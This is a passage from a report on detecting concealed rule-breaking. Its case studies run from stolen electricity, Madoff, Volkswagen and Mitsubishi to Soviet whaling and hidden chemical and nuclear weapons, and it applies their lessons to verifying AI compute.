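This was weaker evidence than the tuna review because one side of the comparison was a prediction. China might have had unusually productive waters or fished them unusually hard. China later cut its catch figure for 2006 by more than 2 million tonnes after a national census, which suggests that Watson and Pauly were right about the direction of the error, though not necessarily about its size.

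### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that by the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. At the peak there were about 4,000 sites. That averages about 24 kilowatts per site, as much as twenty typical American homes use.

Utilities can find some hidden growers from their electricity bills. Sacramento's utility gave police a list of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. But a grower who taps the line before it reaches the meter may have a normal bill. BC Hydro, British Columbia's electricity company, therefore compared the power it sent down each feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood, with the power its customers' meters recorded. The two should match, apart from ordinary losses in the wires.

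On a whole feeder, this comparison has the same problem as the balance at a large plutonium plant. A typical feeder carries around 6 megawatts, so one grower takes about 0.4% of it, which ordinary losses could easily hide. A transformer that serves a few homes carries so little power that the same theft might be half the load or more. Measuring at more points solves the problem because each balance then covers less power. BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices and could estimate where on the line the power was disappearing.

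BC Hydro eventually cut electricity theft by more than 80%, though some of the fall may have had other causes, such as Canada's legalisation of cannabis in 2018. The utility was unusually well placed to find thieves because it owned the lines, could put meters where it liked, and lost money for as long as theft went undetected. Parshall proposes using the same method to find undeclared AI chips, but a regulator would first have to get the data from the utilities.

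Repeated comparisons can also be more accurate than the instruments' ratings suggest. Parshall examined two meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology. Each was rated to within 0.5%, but they agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. A meter that always reads slightly high distorts the measured total, but it interferes much less with detecting a sudden change.

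### Bernard Madoff's returns

Bernard Madoff ran an investment business in New York that reported steady profits in good markets and bad. In 1999 Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm in Boston, tried to work out Madoff's method so that his own firm could offer something similar, and concluded that nobody could produce such results. Madoff had reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the American stock market had fallen in 28. Madoff said he bought shares and limited his losses with contracts called options, but this strategy would have required more options than existed on the exchange where he supposedly bought them.

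The lack of options is the stronger of the two arguments, because nobody can hold more of something than exists. It amounts to a simple material balance. Smooth returns are only improbable, and there are several ways of getting them, some legal. (Outsiders later doubted LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' reports of their own borrowing costs, on similar statistical grounds.) The shortage of options did not show where the money was going, however. Markopolos himself thought Madoff might be running a Ponzi scheme, in which new investors' money pays the old ones, or might be making real profits by illegally trading ahead of his customers' orders.

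Markopolos took his analysis to the SEC in May 2000 and again in 2001. In 2005 he sent a much longer document that listed about thirty warning signs and argued that a Ponzi scheme was by far the more likely explanation. The SEC opened an investigation, and in 2006 Madoff gave its staff the number of his account at the central depository that holds shares for American brokers. He later said he had expected to be caught, since one enquiry to the depository would have shown that the shares did not exist. The staff never followed up. According to the SEC's inspector general, they were inexperienced and did not understand how the supposed strategy worked, and some distrusted Markopolos's motives.

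The fraud ended only because Madoff ran out of cash when investors asked for billions of dollars during the 2008 financial crisis. He confessed to his sons, who told the authorities, and the FBI arrested him on 11 December. His customers' latest statements showed a total of nearly $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

UNSCOM and the SEC both had an account that did not add up. UNSCOM had experts who could see what was wrong with Iraq's account, and its inspectors looked for records that would prove it. The SEC's staff had a way to settle the matter in a day but did not use it. If Markopolos's first submission counts as specific and credible evidence, the first revelation came in 2000, more than eight years before confirmation. Whether it counts is debatable, because he had not yet ruled out an innocent source of the money. Madoff said the fraud started in the early 1990s, so it continued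 for about as long after an outsider had worked out that something was wrong as it had before.

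## Outside researchers, journalists and competitors

Harry Markopolos could tell from Madoff's reported returns that something was wrong, but he could not make the depository show him the account. Most outsiders, such as university laboratories, newspapers and rival companies, also have no right to enter a site or subpoena documents. If they accuse a company, they may have to defend themselves in court.

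Outsiders can still test commercially available products, combine public records, buy satellite images and publish findings that officials would rather keep quiet. Scientists detected banned CFC-11 without visiting a factory, and outside estimates of AI training compute rely on published details of models and chips.

Journalists and short sellers each exposed a sizeable share of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. The *Financial Times* began questioning the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard in 2015, but the company took five years to admit that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. During that time, Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. In January 2020 the short seller Muddy Waters published an anonymous report that exposed invented sales at the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, about nine months after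 the fraud began. The report was based partly on video of customers in the chain's shops.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that helps form smog, a car may emit. The limit for the cars in this case was about 0.04 grams per kilometre. To show that a model complies, the manufacturer runs it through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory.

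In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the emissions limit and still attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat. The pattern of speeds used in the emissions test was public, and they wrote software to recognise it. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen installed this "defeat device" in its American diesel cars from the 2009 model year.

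Official checks missed Volkswagen's defeat devices. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that carmakers had to retest cars after selling them, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. A car that could recognise the standard laboratory test could pass these checks too. The EPA had been catching manufacturers with defeat devices since the 1970s, and in 1973 it had accused Volkswagen itself of using them.

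The people who exposed Volkswagen were trying to show that diesel cars could be clean. European researchers had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted four to seven times the legal limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, expected American diesel cars to be cleaner because American rules were stricter, and wanted to use them to show European lawmakers that carmakers could do better. "But we ended up finding the opposite," John German of the ICCT said in the University of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*.

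The ICCT hired a laboratory at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The researchers had planned to run the tests around their university and in northern Florida, but moved to southern California because they could find suitable cars there. This helped because the California Air Resources Board had a certification laboratory nearby and could test the same Volkswagens on rollers.

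*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests, carried out in spring 2013 on just three cars. The researchers rented two and got the third from a private owner. Each car carried a portable instrument that analysed its exhaust as it drove. The five routes covered a Los Angeles motorway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres. The researchers also drove one of the Volkswagens, a Passat, nearly 4,000 kilometres on a trip between Los Angeles and Seattle.

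| Car | Emissions in the laboratory | Emissions on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

According to LSA Magazine (2016), German at first thought the car was faulty, while the testers suspected their equipment and kept recalibrating it. They checked the portable instrument's accuracy by running it alongside the laboratory's equipment on the Passat. The instruments and passengers made the Volkswagens about 10% heavier than in the official test, but that could hardly account for a fifteenfold excess. The road tests also started with a warm engine, which should have reduced emissions. The Passat met the limit when cruising at a steady 120 kilometres an hour on flat road,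 so its emission controls could work outside the laboratory.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of fraud. In their report, they called the cars A, B and C and warned against drawing general conclusions from three vehicles. They looked for technical explanations. When the Jetta's emissions rose further while it was burning soot out of its filter, for instance, they supported their explanation with an article by Volkswagen engineers. Prosecutors later indicted two of those engineers over the defeat device. The researchers could measure the cars' emissions, but they had no power to make Volkswagen explain its software.

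Regulators did have that power, because every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate. Carder and colleagues presented their data publicly on 30 March 2014 and delivered the final report in May. The California board, working with the EPA, then tested cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen employees responded with data and presentations that made the problem look like an innocent technical fault. In December 2014 the company announced a voluntary recall.

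Meanwhile, Volkswagen's engineers were improving the defeat device by adding a check on the angle of the steering wheel to help the software recognise a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars through an update it said would improve durability and emissions. This would have made the cheating even harder to detect for regulators who relied on the laboratory test.

Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California Air Resources Board on 3 September 2015 that the cars had a defeat device. The board's public announcement on 18 September, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covered about 482,000 cars and credited the West Virginia researchers with raising the first questions. The total later rose to about 590,000. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, on top of much larger civil settlements.

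The first cars went on sale in 2008, so the concealment lasted about five years if the 2013 road measurements count as the first revelation. Confirmation came about seven years after sales began. The measurements were specific and credible evidence that the cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but they did not show why. If the first revelation requires evidence of the software itself, it may not have come until regulators investigated.

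The discovery also involved some luck. If the researchers had tested three BMWs, they might have got the reassuring result they wanted. The BMW was still a useful comparison, because its result weakened any argument that a diesel car could not meet the limit on ordinary roads.

An outsider's motives can make its findings easier to dismiss. The same university laboratory later tested two Fiat Chrysler diesel vehicles. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the company complained that a law firm suing carmakers appeared to have paid for the work and that the laboratory would not discuss its methods. Fiat Chrysler had an interest in discrediting the tests, but the complaint would have been much harder to make about the 2014 study, which described its routes, instruments and calculations in detail.

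### Mitsubishi's fuel economy

Nissan discovered Mitsubishi Motors' cheating through ordinary engineering work. From June 2013, Mitsubishi supplied Nissan with two minicar models, the Dayz and Dayz Roox, which Nissan sold under its own name. While developing the next generation, Nissan measured the existing cars' fuel consumption for reference, and its figures did not match Mitsubishi's.

Nissan asked Mitsubishi to review the figure it had used for running resistance, the drag from the tyres and the air. A laboratory uses this figure to make its rollers imitate a real road, and setting it too low makes a car look more economical. Mitsubishi investigated and admitted in a statement on 20 April 2016 that it had set the figure too low (reproduced in The Auto Channel's *Mitsubishi (MMC) MiniCar MPG Cheating*, 2016). The false figures covered 625,000 cars, about three-quarters of which Mitsubishi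 had supplied to Nissan. They overstated fuel economy by up to 10%, according to The Hill's *Mitsubishi admits to decades of improper fuel testing*.

Mitsubishi Motors' *Regarding the Report to MLIT Concerning Improper Conduct in Fuel Consumption Testing* reports that the company raised its fuel economy target five times during development, from 26.4 to 29.2 kilometres per litre. The staff in charge believed they had to meet the targets, although the targets were probably out of reach. The company applied for certification in February 2013, so the false figures for the minicars had gone undetected for at most about three years when Nissan found the discrepancy.

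Within a week of its first admission, Mitsubishi said that for 25 years it had used test methods that broke Japanese rules (Fortune, *Mitsubishi Just Admitted It Used Dodgy Mileage Data for 25 years*, 2016), though it may not have been deliberately deceiving anyone for that whole period. In August, Japan's transport ministry found that the company had overstated the fuel economy of eight more models (Toh, *Mitsubishi Overstated Its Mileage For 8 More Models, Japan Says*, 2016).

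Employees had raised the problem earlier. Fortune's *Here's What Investigators Concluded About Mitsubishi's Cheating Scandal* (2016) reports that in 2005 a new employee said the testing division was making up figures, and managers dismissed the concern. In 2011 staff reported other falsifications in a compliance survey, but nobody passed their answers to senior management. Neither warning seems to have reached anyone outside the company.

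Ordinary drivers were unlikely to expose the false figures. Fuel consumption depends on how and where people drive, so an owner who gets 10% fewer kilometres per litre than advertised has little reason to suspect fraud. Nissan was both a customer and a competitor. It had test equipment and engineers who knew what the figure should be, and it sold most of the cars under its own name. A rival that sold none of the cars would have had less reason to measure them so carefully, and if it was testing its own cars too generously, it might have preferred not to draw attention to the subject.

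### The squid fleet off North Korea

Outsiders can locate fishing boats using several kinds of satellite data. Many ships broadcast their position by radio, and satellites pick up the signals, but a crew that is fishing illegally can stop transmitting. Park and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating Dark Fishing Fleets in North Korea*, therefore combined the broadcasts with three other methods. Radar detects metal hulls through cloud and darkness. Optical images show the type of boat, such as a pair of trawlers pulling one net between them. Night-time sensors pick up the bright lamps that many squid boats use to attract their catch.

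"Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea" (Park et al., 2020) found that more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fished illegally in North Korean waters in 2017, and more than 700 in 2018. It estimated the catch at over 164,000 tonnes of squid, worth more than $440 million, about as much as Japan and South Korea caught together. The boats were poaching if North Korea had not agreed to the fishing, and if it had sold them permission, the sale would have conflicted with sanctions that the UN adopted during 2017.

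The count of boats is more reliable than the estimate of the catch, because satellites cannot measure how much squid a boat is carrying. The study appeared about three years after the first season it covered. A published study alone therefore gives a late warning, though the methods could work much faster if someone ran them routinely.

### Civilian analysts of nuclear sites

Civilians also use satellite images to follow nuclear weapons programmes. Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy* counts 17 major groups or individuals who do this, including university teams, former weapons inspectors and campaigners. One hobbyist, a coin dealer in Tennessee, has made one of the world's most detailed maps of North Korea. Until the early 2000s, only governments had access to most of the useful images. Commercial images are now sharp enough to distinguish types of car, and some companies photograph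 the same place several times a day.

Civilian analysts located North Korea's first two nuclear tests years before the country confirmed the sites. They also estimated what a new reactor at Yongbyon could do, and showed that Kim Jong Un's claim of a successful submarine missile test in 2016 was false. David Schmerler, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, used objects in an official photograph to measure North Korea's first nuclear device and identify the building it was in. Because none of this work is secret, governments can share it with each other and the public, which they often cannot do with their own intelligence.

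These successes all concerned countries or sites that people already suspected. Civilian analysts worked out the size and function of the Natanz enrichment plant after an opposition group had disclosed the site. In September 2020, after an explosion at Natanz, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation announced that the country was building a new underground facility. According to Planet, a satellite company, the announcement prompted Jeffrey Lewis to join a worldwide race to find it. Analysts who know that a new building exists can compare images from before and after the announcement, but their task is much harder if they do not know which country to look at.

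Critics point out that these analysts are sometimes wrong. Amateurs have mistaken a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site and the round foundation of a hotel for the start of a nuclear facility. In 2011 a Georgetown University professor and students suggested that China was hiding thousands more nuclear weapons in tunnels than American intelligence estimated. The claim was wrong, but it made national headlines and led to congressional hearings, and officials had to spend time defending accurate estimates.

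Government analysts make similar mistakes, as the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri showed, but very few people can check a secret claim, whereas anyone with the same commercial image can check a civilian analyst's. Lewis's team discredited the supposed enrichment plant at Matiran in a week, partly by making a three-dimensional model that showed the building was too small for the equipment. Public correction is not always that quick, and the Georgetown claim had already caused trouble by the time people accepted that it was wrong.

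A government or campaign group can also feed analysts false material. The group behind the Matiran claim wanted to derail negotiations with Iran, according to Defense One, but it had been right about Natanz. Its motives and record therefore would not have settled whether to believe the claim. Satellite images could settle it, because they came from a company archive that the group did not control.

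Accurate tips are harder to guard against. A government that wants to embarrass an enemy can give analysts the location of a real secret site and say nothing about its allies' sites. The analysts may confirm the tip correctly and still give the public a distorted picture of who is cheating. They can reduce this problem by choosing some of their own targets, but many lack the time and money to do so.

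Publishing a discovery can also show the concealer what to hide. Some evidence suggests that China began concealing military sites more carefully because of the detail visible on Google Earth. After Schmerler measured the North Korean device, the next official photograph of a warhead showed it in an otherwise empty room, though nobody outside North Korea knows whether his work was the reason.

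## Regime collapse and disclosure by governments

Some concealments end only when the authority behind them falls, or when it decides that secrecy no longer pays. A large hidden activity usually produces accurate internal records, because managers need true figures to plan the work and pay the staff. While the authority is in power it keeps those records secret, and employees who talk about them may go to prison. A new government can open the archives, and witnesses have less to fear from it. It can also gain by confessing, since the blame falls on its predecessor and other countries may reward its honesty. (Something similar can happen when an auditing firm collapses, as Arthur Andersen did in 2002, and new auditors take over its clients' books.)

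A new government may prefer to keep a secret it has inherited. In 1993 an adviser to Russia's president told foreign scientists that Soviet whaling figures were false, while Britain and the United States were still challenging Russia over the remains of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Soviet whaling had ended in 1987, so few people in Moscow had much to lose by admitting the false figures, but the weapons work probably still had powerful supporters.

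### Soviet whaling

In 1946 fifteen countries signed a convention to regulate whaling. The International Whaling Commission, which runs it, set catch limits and seasons, protected some species, and banned the killing of undersized whales and nursing mothers. Whalers had to report the species, sex, length and location of every whale they caught. The Soviet Union signed the convention, but from 1948 its fleets broke these rules and sent in false figures. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet whalers killed about 534,000 whales and did not report almost 179,000 of them. The table shows the main species they caught in the Antarctic between 1946 and 1986.

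| Species | Reported catch | True catch |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The fleets killed about 18 humpbacks for every one they reported. Two of the fleets took 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. The gap was smaller in the North Pacific, where 7,334 humpbacks were killed and 4,680 were reported.

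Fin whales are an exception, because the fleets reported more than they caught. Fin whales were legal to hunt, so reporting extra ones may have helped to account for oil and meat from protected species. If so, the falsifiers were guarding against anyone who compared the reported catch with the products. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey instead suggests that over-reporting made the fleets seem to reach the season's limit sooner, which sent rival fleets home. Ivashchenko and Clapham took a quick look at the figures and doubted that the over-reporting was large enough for that.

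Soviet planners set whaling targets with little regard for how many whales were left. Crews that met their target earned a bonus of 25 to 60% of their salary, and planners often used one year's catch as the next year's target. In 1966, government inspectors on one North Pacific fleet recorded that it had caught 4,391 of its 6,006 whales illegally and had still missed its target. According to a secret report from 1961, 60% of the whales caught in the Antarctic were illegal. The government therefore knew a good deal about the cheating from its own records.

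The false figures also led the Commission to make a bad rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it cut the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards females, which the Soviet fleets had already severely depleted.

In November 1993 Alexei Yablokov, the Russian president's adviser on ecology and health, told a conference in Texas that much, if not all, of the Soviet whale catch data from the 1960s and 1970s was fabricated, according to *Commercial Whaling* (1994), a briefing from the animal welfare group IFAW. The US agency NOAA Fisheries reports that Yablokov had also spoken that year with one of its biologists, Robert Brownell. Former Soviet biologists then came forward and helped foreign colleagues correct the figures.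 Revealing the secret fleet reports had been a crime under Soviet law, but researchers later found many of them in Russian public archives and also interviewed the whalers.

### What other whaling countries suspected

Foreign whalers had distrusted the Soviet fleets since the early 1950s, mainly because they saw them killing whales out of season. The Soviets said that ships that arrived early or left late had stopped in the tropics to train harpooners. The British whaler H. K. Salvesen tried and failed to organise a boycott of the Commission's 1954 meeting in Moscow. At meetings in Norway in 1960, critics said that the Soviet delegates voted for strict limits because only their competitors would obey them.

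The Soviet data also looked wrong. In the early 1960s the Commission asked three independent scientists to assess the Antarctic whale populations. One of them, Sidney Holt, recalled that other countries' figures showed whales becoming steadily smaller and harder to find, while the Soviet figures were "all over the place". A Soviet fleet captain, Alexei Solyanik, advised Holt not to waste too much time on the Soviet figures. The scientists left out most of the Soviet data and analysed the rest. This was sensible for counting whales, but it left the strange figures unexplained.

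Humpbacks off eastern Australia and New Zealand became so scarce that the whaling stations on shore closed. By 1963 the only plausible explanation was a large illegal catch. In 1965 the biologist Chittleborough published evidence that pointed to Soviet fleets, but nobody followed it up. Researchers had fired marked tags into humpbacks for whalers to return when they killed the animals. Soviet fleets had returned two of these tags but reported finding one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale.

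Countries that suspected the Soviet Union had reasons to keep quiet. They feared that it would leave the convention if they accused it openly. Under the convention, each country was also expected to report its own violations, but there was no procedure for reporting another country's. Some other countries had violations of their own to hide. Japanese whaling stations, for example, falsified the sex and length of the sperm whales they caught.

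The most visible clue was that the Soviet Union doubled its Antarctic whaling fleets from two to four between 1959 and 1962, even though it had agreed to take only 20% of the catch there. Other countries may have assumed an innocent explanation, that the Soviet Union was willing to whale at a loss because it had a planned economy. Its true share of the catch in the 1962–63 season was almost 34%.

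The Soviet government knew that international observers on the ships would expose this. According to the secret 1961 report, humpbacks would "disappear from the catch completely" under international inspection. Norway had proposed observers in 1954, but a procedural rule kept the idea off the agenda until 1957. Norway and the Netherlands then left the convention for a time in a dispute over quotas, and the Soviet Union refused to discuss observers until they returned. It then wanted to wait until five governments had ratified a division of the catch. It also said observers on its ships should come from communist countries, and later that it would accept no observers without a new division of the catch.

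The Commission's first agreement on observers expired in 1966 without coming into operation. Members approved a scheme only in 1971, and it started the following year. Even then, the Soviet Union and Japan exchanged observers with each other. Some illegal catches continued with the knowledge of Japanese observers, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. But the large-scale cheating stopped in 1972. Even poor observers may have been a considerable deterrent, although by then there were also far fewer whales to catch.

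The Soviet Union hid its whale catches for 45 years if Yablokov's speech counts as the first revelation, or for about 17 if the article on the two tags does. The tags were specific evidence, but of only two false entries, and nobody outside the Soviet Union seems to have guessed how many more there were.

### Romania and Albania

In 1985 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium from uranium irradiated in a research reactor. Romania belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and should have told the IAEA. A revolution overthrew Ceaușescu in December 1989, and in 1992 the new government reported the experiment and invited inspectors to investigate. The concealment lasted between six and seven years, including more than two after the revolution.

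The amount was one 80,000th of the IAEA's significant quantity, far too little for a material balance to reveal, so inspectors probably could not have found the experiment without help. The new government could admit to it with little risk, because the amount was harmless and the people responsible had lost power.

Albania's case involved much more dangerous material but probably no concealment. In 2003 it told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention, that it had found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in a mountain bunker. Most of it was mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs. The communist government had acquired the stock in the 1970s, probably from China. When Albania joined the convention in 1994, apparently no one in office remembered that the stock existed.

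Albania did not declare its stock until about six years after the convention came into force. It seems to have lost its knowledge of the weapons because of the same kind of upheaval that led to Romania's admission. The people who ran a secret programme may be the only ones who know what they stored and where, and that knowledge can be lost when they leave.

### Libya's partial confession

Libya gave up its nuclear programme while Muammar Gaddafi was still in power. It had imported nuclear material and run experiments without telling the IAEA since the early 1980s. Hansen writes that in 2000 the CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman to help track A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which was supplying Libya with centrifuges. According to Hansen, this led to information that made a seizure possible. In October 2003 American and British officials stopped the *BBC China*, a ship taking centrifuge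 equipment to Libya. Gaddafi renounced the programme that December.

Libya had been negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States since March of that year and wanted relief from sanctions, so the order of events alone does not show that the seizure forced its decision. Bowen and colleagues judge only that the intelligence increased the pressure on Libya and helped to "accelerate and cement" its choice. The seizure probably did more to limit what Libya could deny than to force the decision. Intelligence agencies first discovered the programme some time between 2000 and October 2003, after about twenty years of concealment, and the renunciation confirmed what they had found.

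Iran wrote to the IAEA in September 2009 for a similar reason. It had realised that foreign intelligence services knew about an enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain near Qom, so it sent what Bowen and colleagues, quoting the *New York Times*, call a "vague, terse letter" about a second site. The American, French and British leaders then published their intelligence. Intelligence agencies should get the credit for detection in such cases, even though the government made the disclosure.

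A government that confesses while still in power can also conceal part of what it has. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities reported a further stock that included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard. Gaddafi's government had hidden this stock for more than seven years while inspectors visited the country to check the declared one. Other governments had treated Libya as a model of voluntary disarmament, which may have made them less inclined to ask whether its declaration was complete.

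### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a district outside Damascus, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month under threat of American air strikes. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities. The OPCW says that all 27 facilities and all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have since been destroyed.

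OPCW inspectors did not believe Syria's chemical weapons declaration was complete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records 26 issues with it since 2014, of which Syria had settled only seven. Some of the other 19 concerned large quantities of agents and munitions. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that the OPCW also blamed the government for two sarin attacks in 2017, three years after the declared stockpile was supposedly gone, so Syria must have either kept some sarin or made more.

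In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons. Syria did none of what the council asked, and in April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of its rights. The members had no stronger sanction of their own, and inspectors could not search places that Assad's forces controlled.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors in, and they began visiting suspected chemical weapons sites in March 2025. The OPCW has information on more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared, and by May 2026 its teams had visited just over 20 of them. Samples from decaying, buried barrels contained chemical warfare agent. Former weapons experts gave interviews, and officials handed over boxes of documents. The OPCW has begun a full inventory of the programme's sites, equipment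 and munitions (OPCW, 2026).

In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026), a reprinted UN report. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*).

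The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November that the organization had verified in August the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). By October the government had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

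Russia, which had supported Assad, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. The new government has an interest in blaming Assad because it wants Syria's suspended rights back. It had also controlled the country for about 17 months before the team found the munitions. But inspectors had been recording gaps in Syria's declaration for a decade before the new government took power, and they can compare the munitions with the documents and with remains from past attacks.

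The concealment began with the false declaration in October 2013. Inspectors were finding gaps by 2014, and the sarin attacks in 2017 were much stronger evidence, so the concealment lasted between one year and three and a half years, depending on which counts as detection. It took more than twelve and a half years to confirm it by finding the weapons.

### South Africa's bombs

South Africa built its six nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so keeping them secret did not breach the treaty, although the country is often listed with these cases. According to Hansen, the white-minority government apparently thought the bombs would protect it from a Soviet-backed invasion by its neighbours. By the end of the 1980s that threat was fading, and majority rule was becoming likely.

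South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then declared its nuclear material to the IAEA but did not mention the weapons until President F. W. de Klerk revealed them to parliament in March 1993. If this silence breached the treaty at all, the breach lasted less than two years.

Other governments had some warning before de Klerk's disclosure. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States. But South Africa kept outsiders unsure of what it had built, and Hansen names the country as an example of successful deception.

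Before going public, the government destroyed the weapon designs and many other documents. Inspectors could still compare the enriched uranium it declared with the enrichment plant's operating records, but they had to rely more on interviews for the history of the weapons. A government that chooses when to disclose has time to destroy evidence first. Assad's officials had much less time to do so because they lost power within days.

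### Missing and ignored evidence

Once a government opens its files, investigators can learn far more than they could from outside. The whaling reports gave catches by species and season for several decades, which investigators could never have learned from the tags and the collapse of the humpback population.

But inspectors cannot count on a revolution, and the damage may be permanent by the time one comes. Researchers recently estimated that there are about 30 North Pacific right whales in the eastern part of that ocean, after Soviet whalers had probably killed most of those that remained there. Disorder can also destroy evidence or let other people obtain weapons. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site after Syria had told the OPCW about them, and the army opened an investigation. Threats forced the OPCW to withdraw its staff from Syria for several weeks in spring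 2026.

Inspectors can prepare for a change of government by keeping a list of unresolved issues. The OPCW had kept such a list open for ten years, so it knew what to ask when the government changed. AI companies change owners and managers much more often than countries change regimes, so requiring them to preserve their computing records might give investigators more chances to uncover past underreporting.

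Other detection channels had produced plenty of evidence of the two largest concealments, Soviet whaling and Syria's chemical weapons, while they were going on. Regime collapse added proof and a sense of scale. Romania's experiment and Libya's extra shells, both small, do seem to have escaped notice until new governments reported them. Accidents had also given early signs of other Soviet secrets. One was the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, which officials explained away.

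This evidence was not simply ignored. The OPCW pursued Syria for years but lacked the power to search. The Whaling Commission's members could have raised the tags or the strange catch figures at any annual meeting, but doing so might have broken up the agreement. A procedure for reporting other countries' violations would have required few resources and made accusations less diplomatically disruptive.

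Hindsight also makes the old suspicions look better founded than they were. When Salvesen called for a boycott, Soviet under-reporting was still fairly small, and Ivashchenko and Clapham think the distrust may have been partly ideological. Other equally confident suspicions, such as those about Iraq's weapons in 2003, turned out to be wrong.

Other whaling countries may also have concealed catches that have not yet come to light. Ivashchenko and Clapham found no evidence that Japan's ocean-going fleets made illegal catches on anything like the Soviet scale, but they suggest that a proper investigation might require significant political change in Japan. Some of what is known about false records at Japan's shore stations comes from a former station manager, who helped publish evidence of them even though there had been no change of regime.

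## How long concealment lasted

The concealments described so far lasted from two months to 45 years. The table lists twenty of them in order of duration, counted from the start of each to when it was first revealed. It leaves out secrets that broke no clear rule, such as South Africa's bombs, and cases with no clear starting date, such as Syria's reactor. A dash means nobody has clearly confirmed the breach or the date is missing.

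| Activity | Field | Onset | First revelation | Confirmation | Years hidden | Evidence | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium declaration | Weapons | May 1992 | July 1992 | April 1993 | 0.2 | Physical trace | Inspectors |
| Luckin Coffee's sales | Finance | Spring 2019 | January 2020 | – | 0.8 | Accounts | Outside investigators |
| Syria's chemical declaration | Weapons | October 2013 | 2014 to 2017 | May 2026 | 1 to 3.5 | Accounts | Inspectors |
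| Squid fishing off North Korea | Fishing and whaling | 2017 | 2020 | – | 3 | Physical trace | Outside researchers |
| Mitsubishi's fuel economy | Pollution and cars | February 2013 | By early 2016 | April 2016 | Up to 3 | Physical trace | Business partner |
| Computer Associates' revenue | Finance | 1998 | April 2001 | By 2005 | 3.3 | Testimony | Journalist |
| Iraq's biological weapons | Weapons | April 1991 | Autumn 1994 | July 1995 | 3.5 | Accounts | Inspectors |
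| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Pollution and cars | 2008 | Spring 2013 | September 2015 | 5 | Physical trace | Outside researchers |
| Banned CFC-11 | Pollution and cars | About 2012 | 2018 | – | 5 to 6 | Physical trace | Outside researchers |
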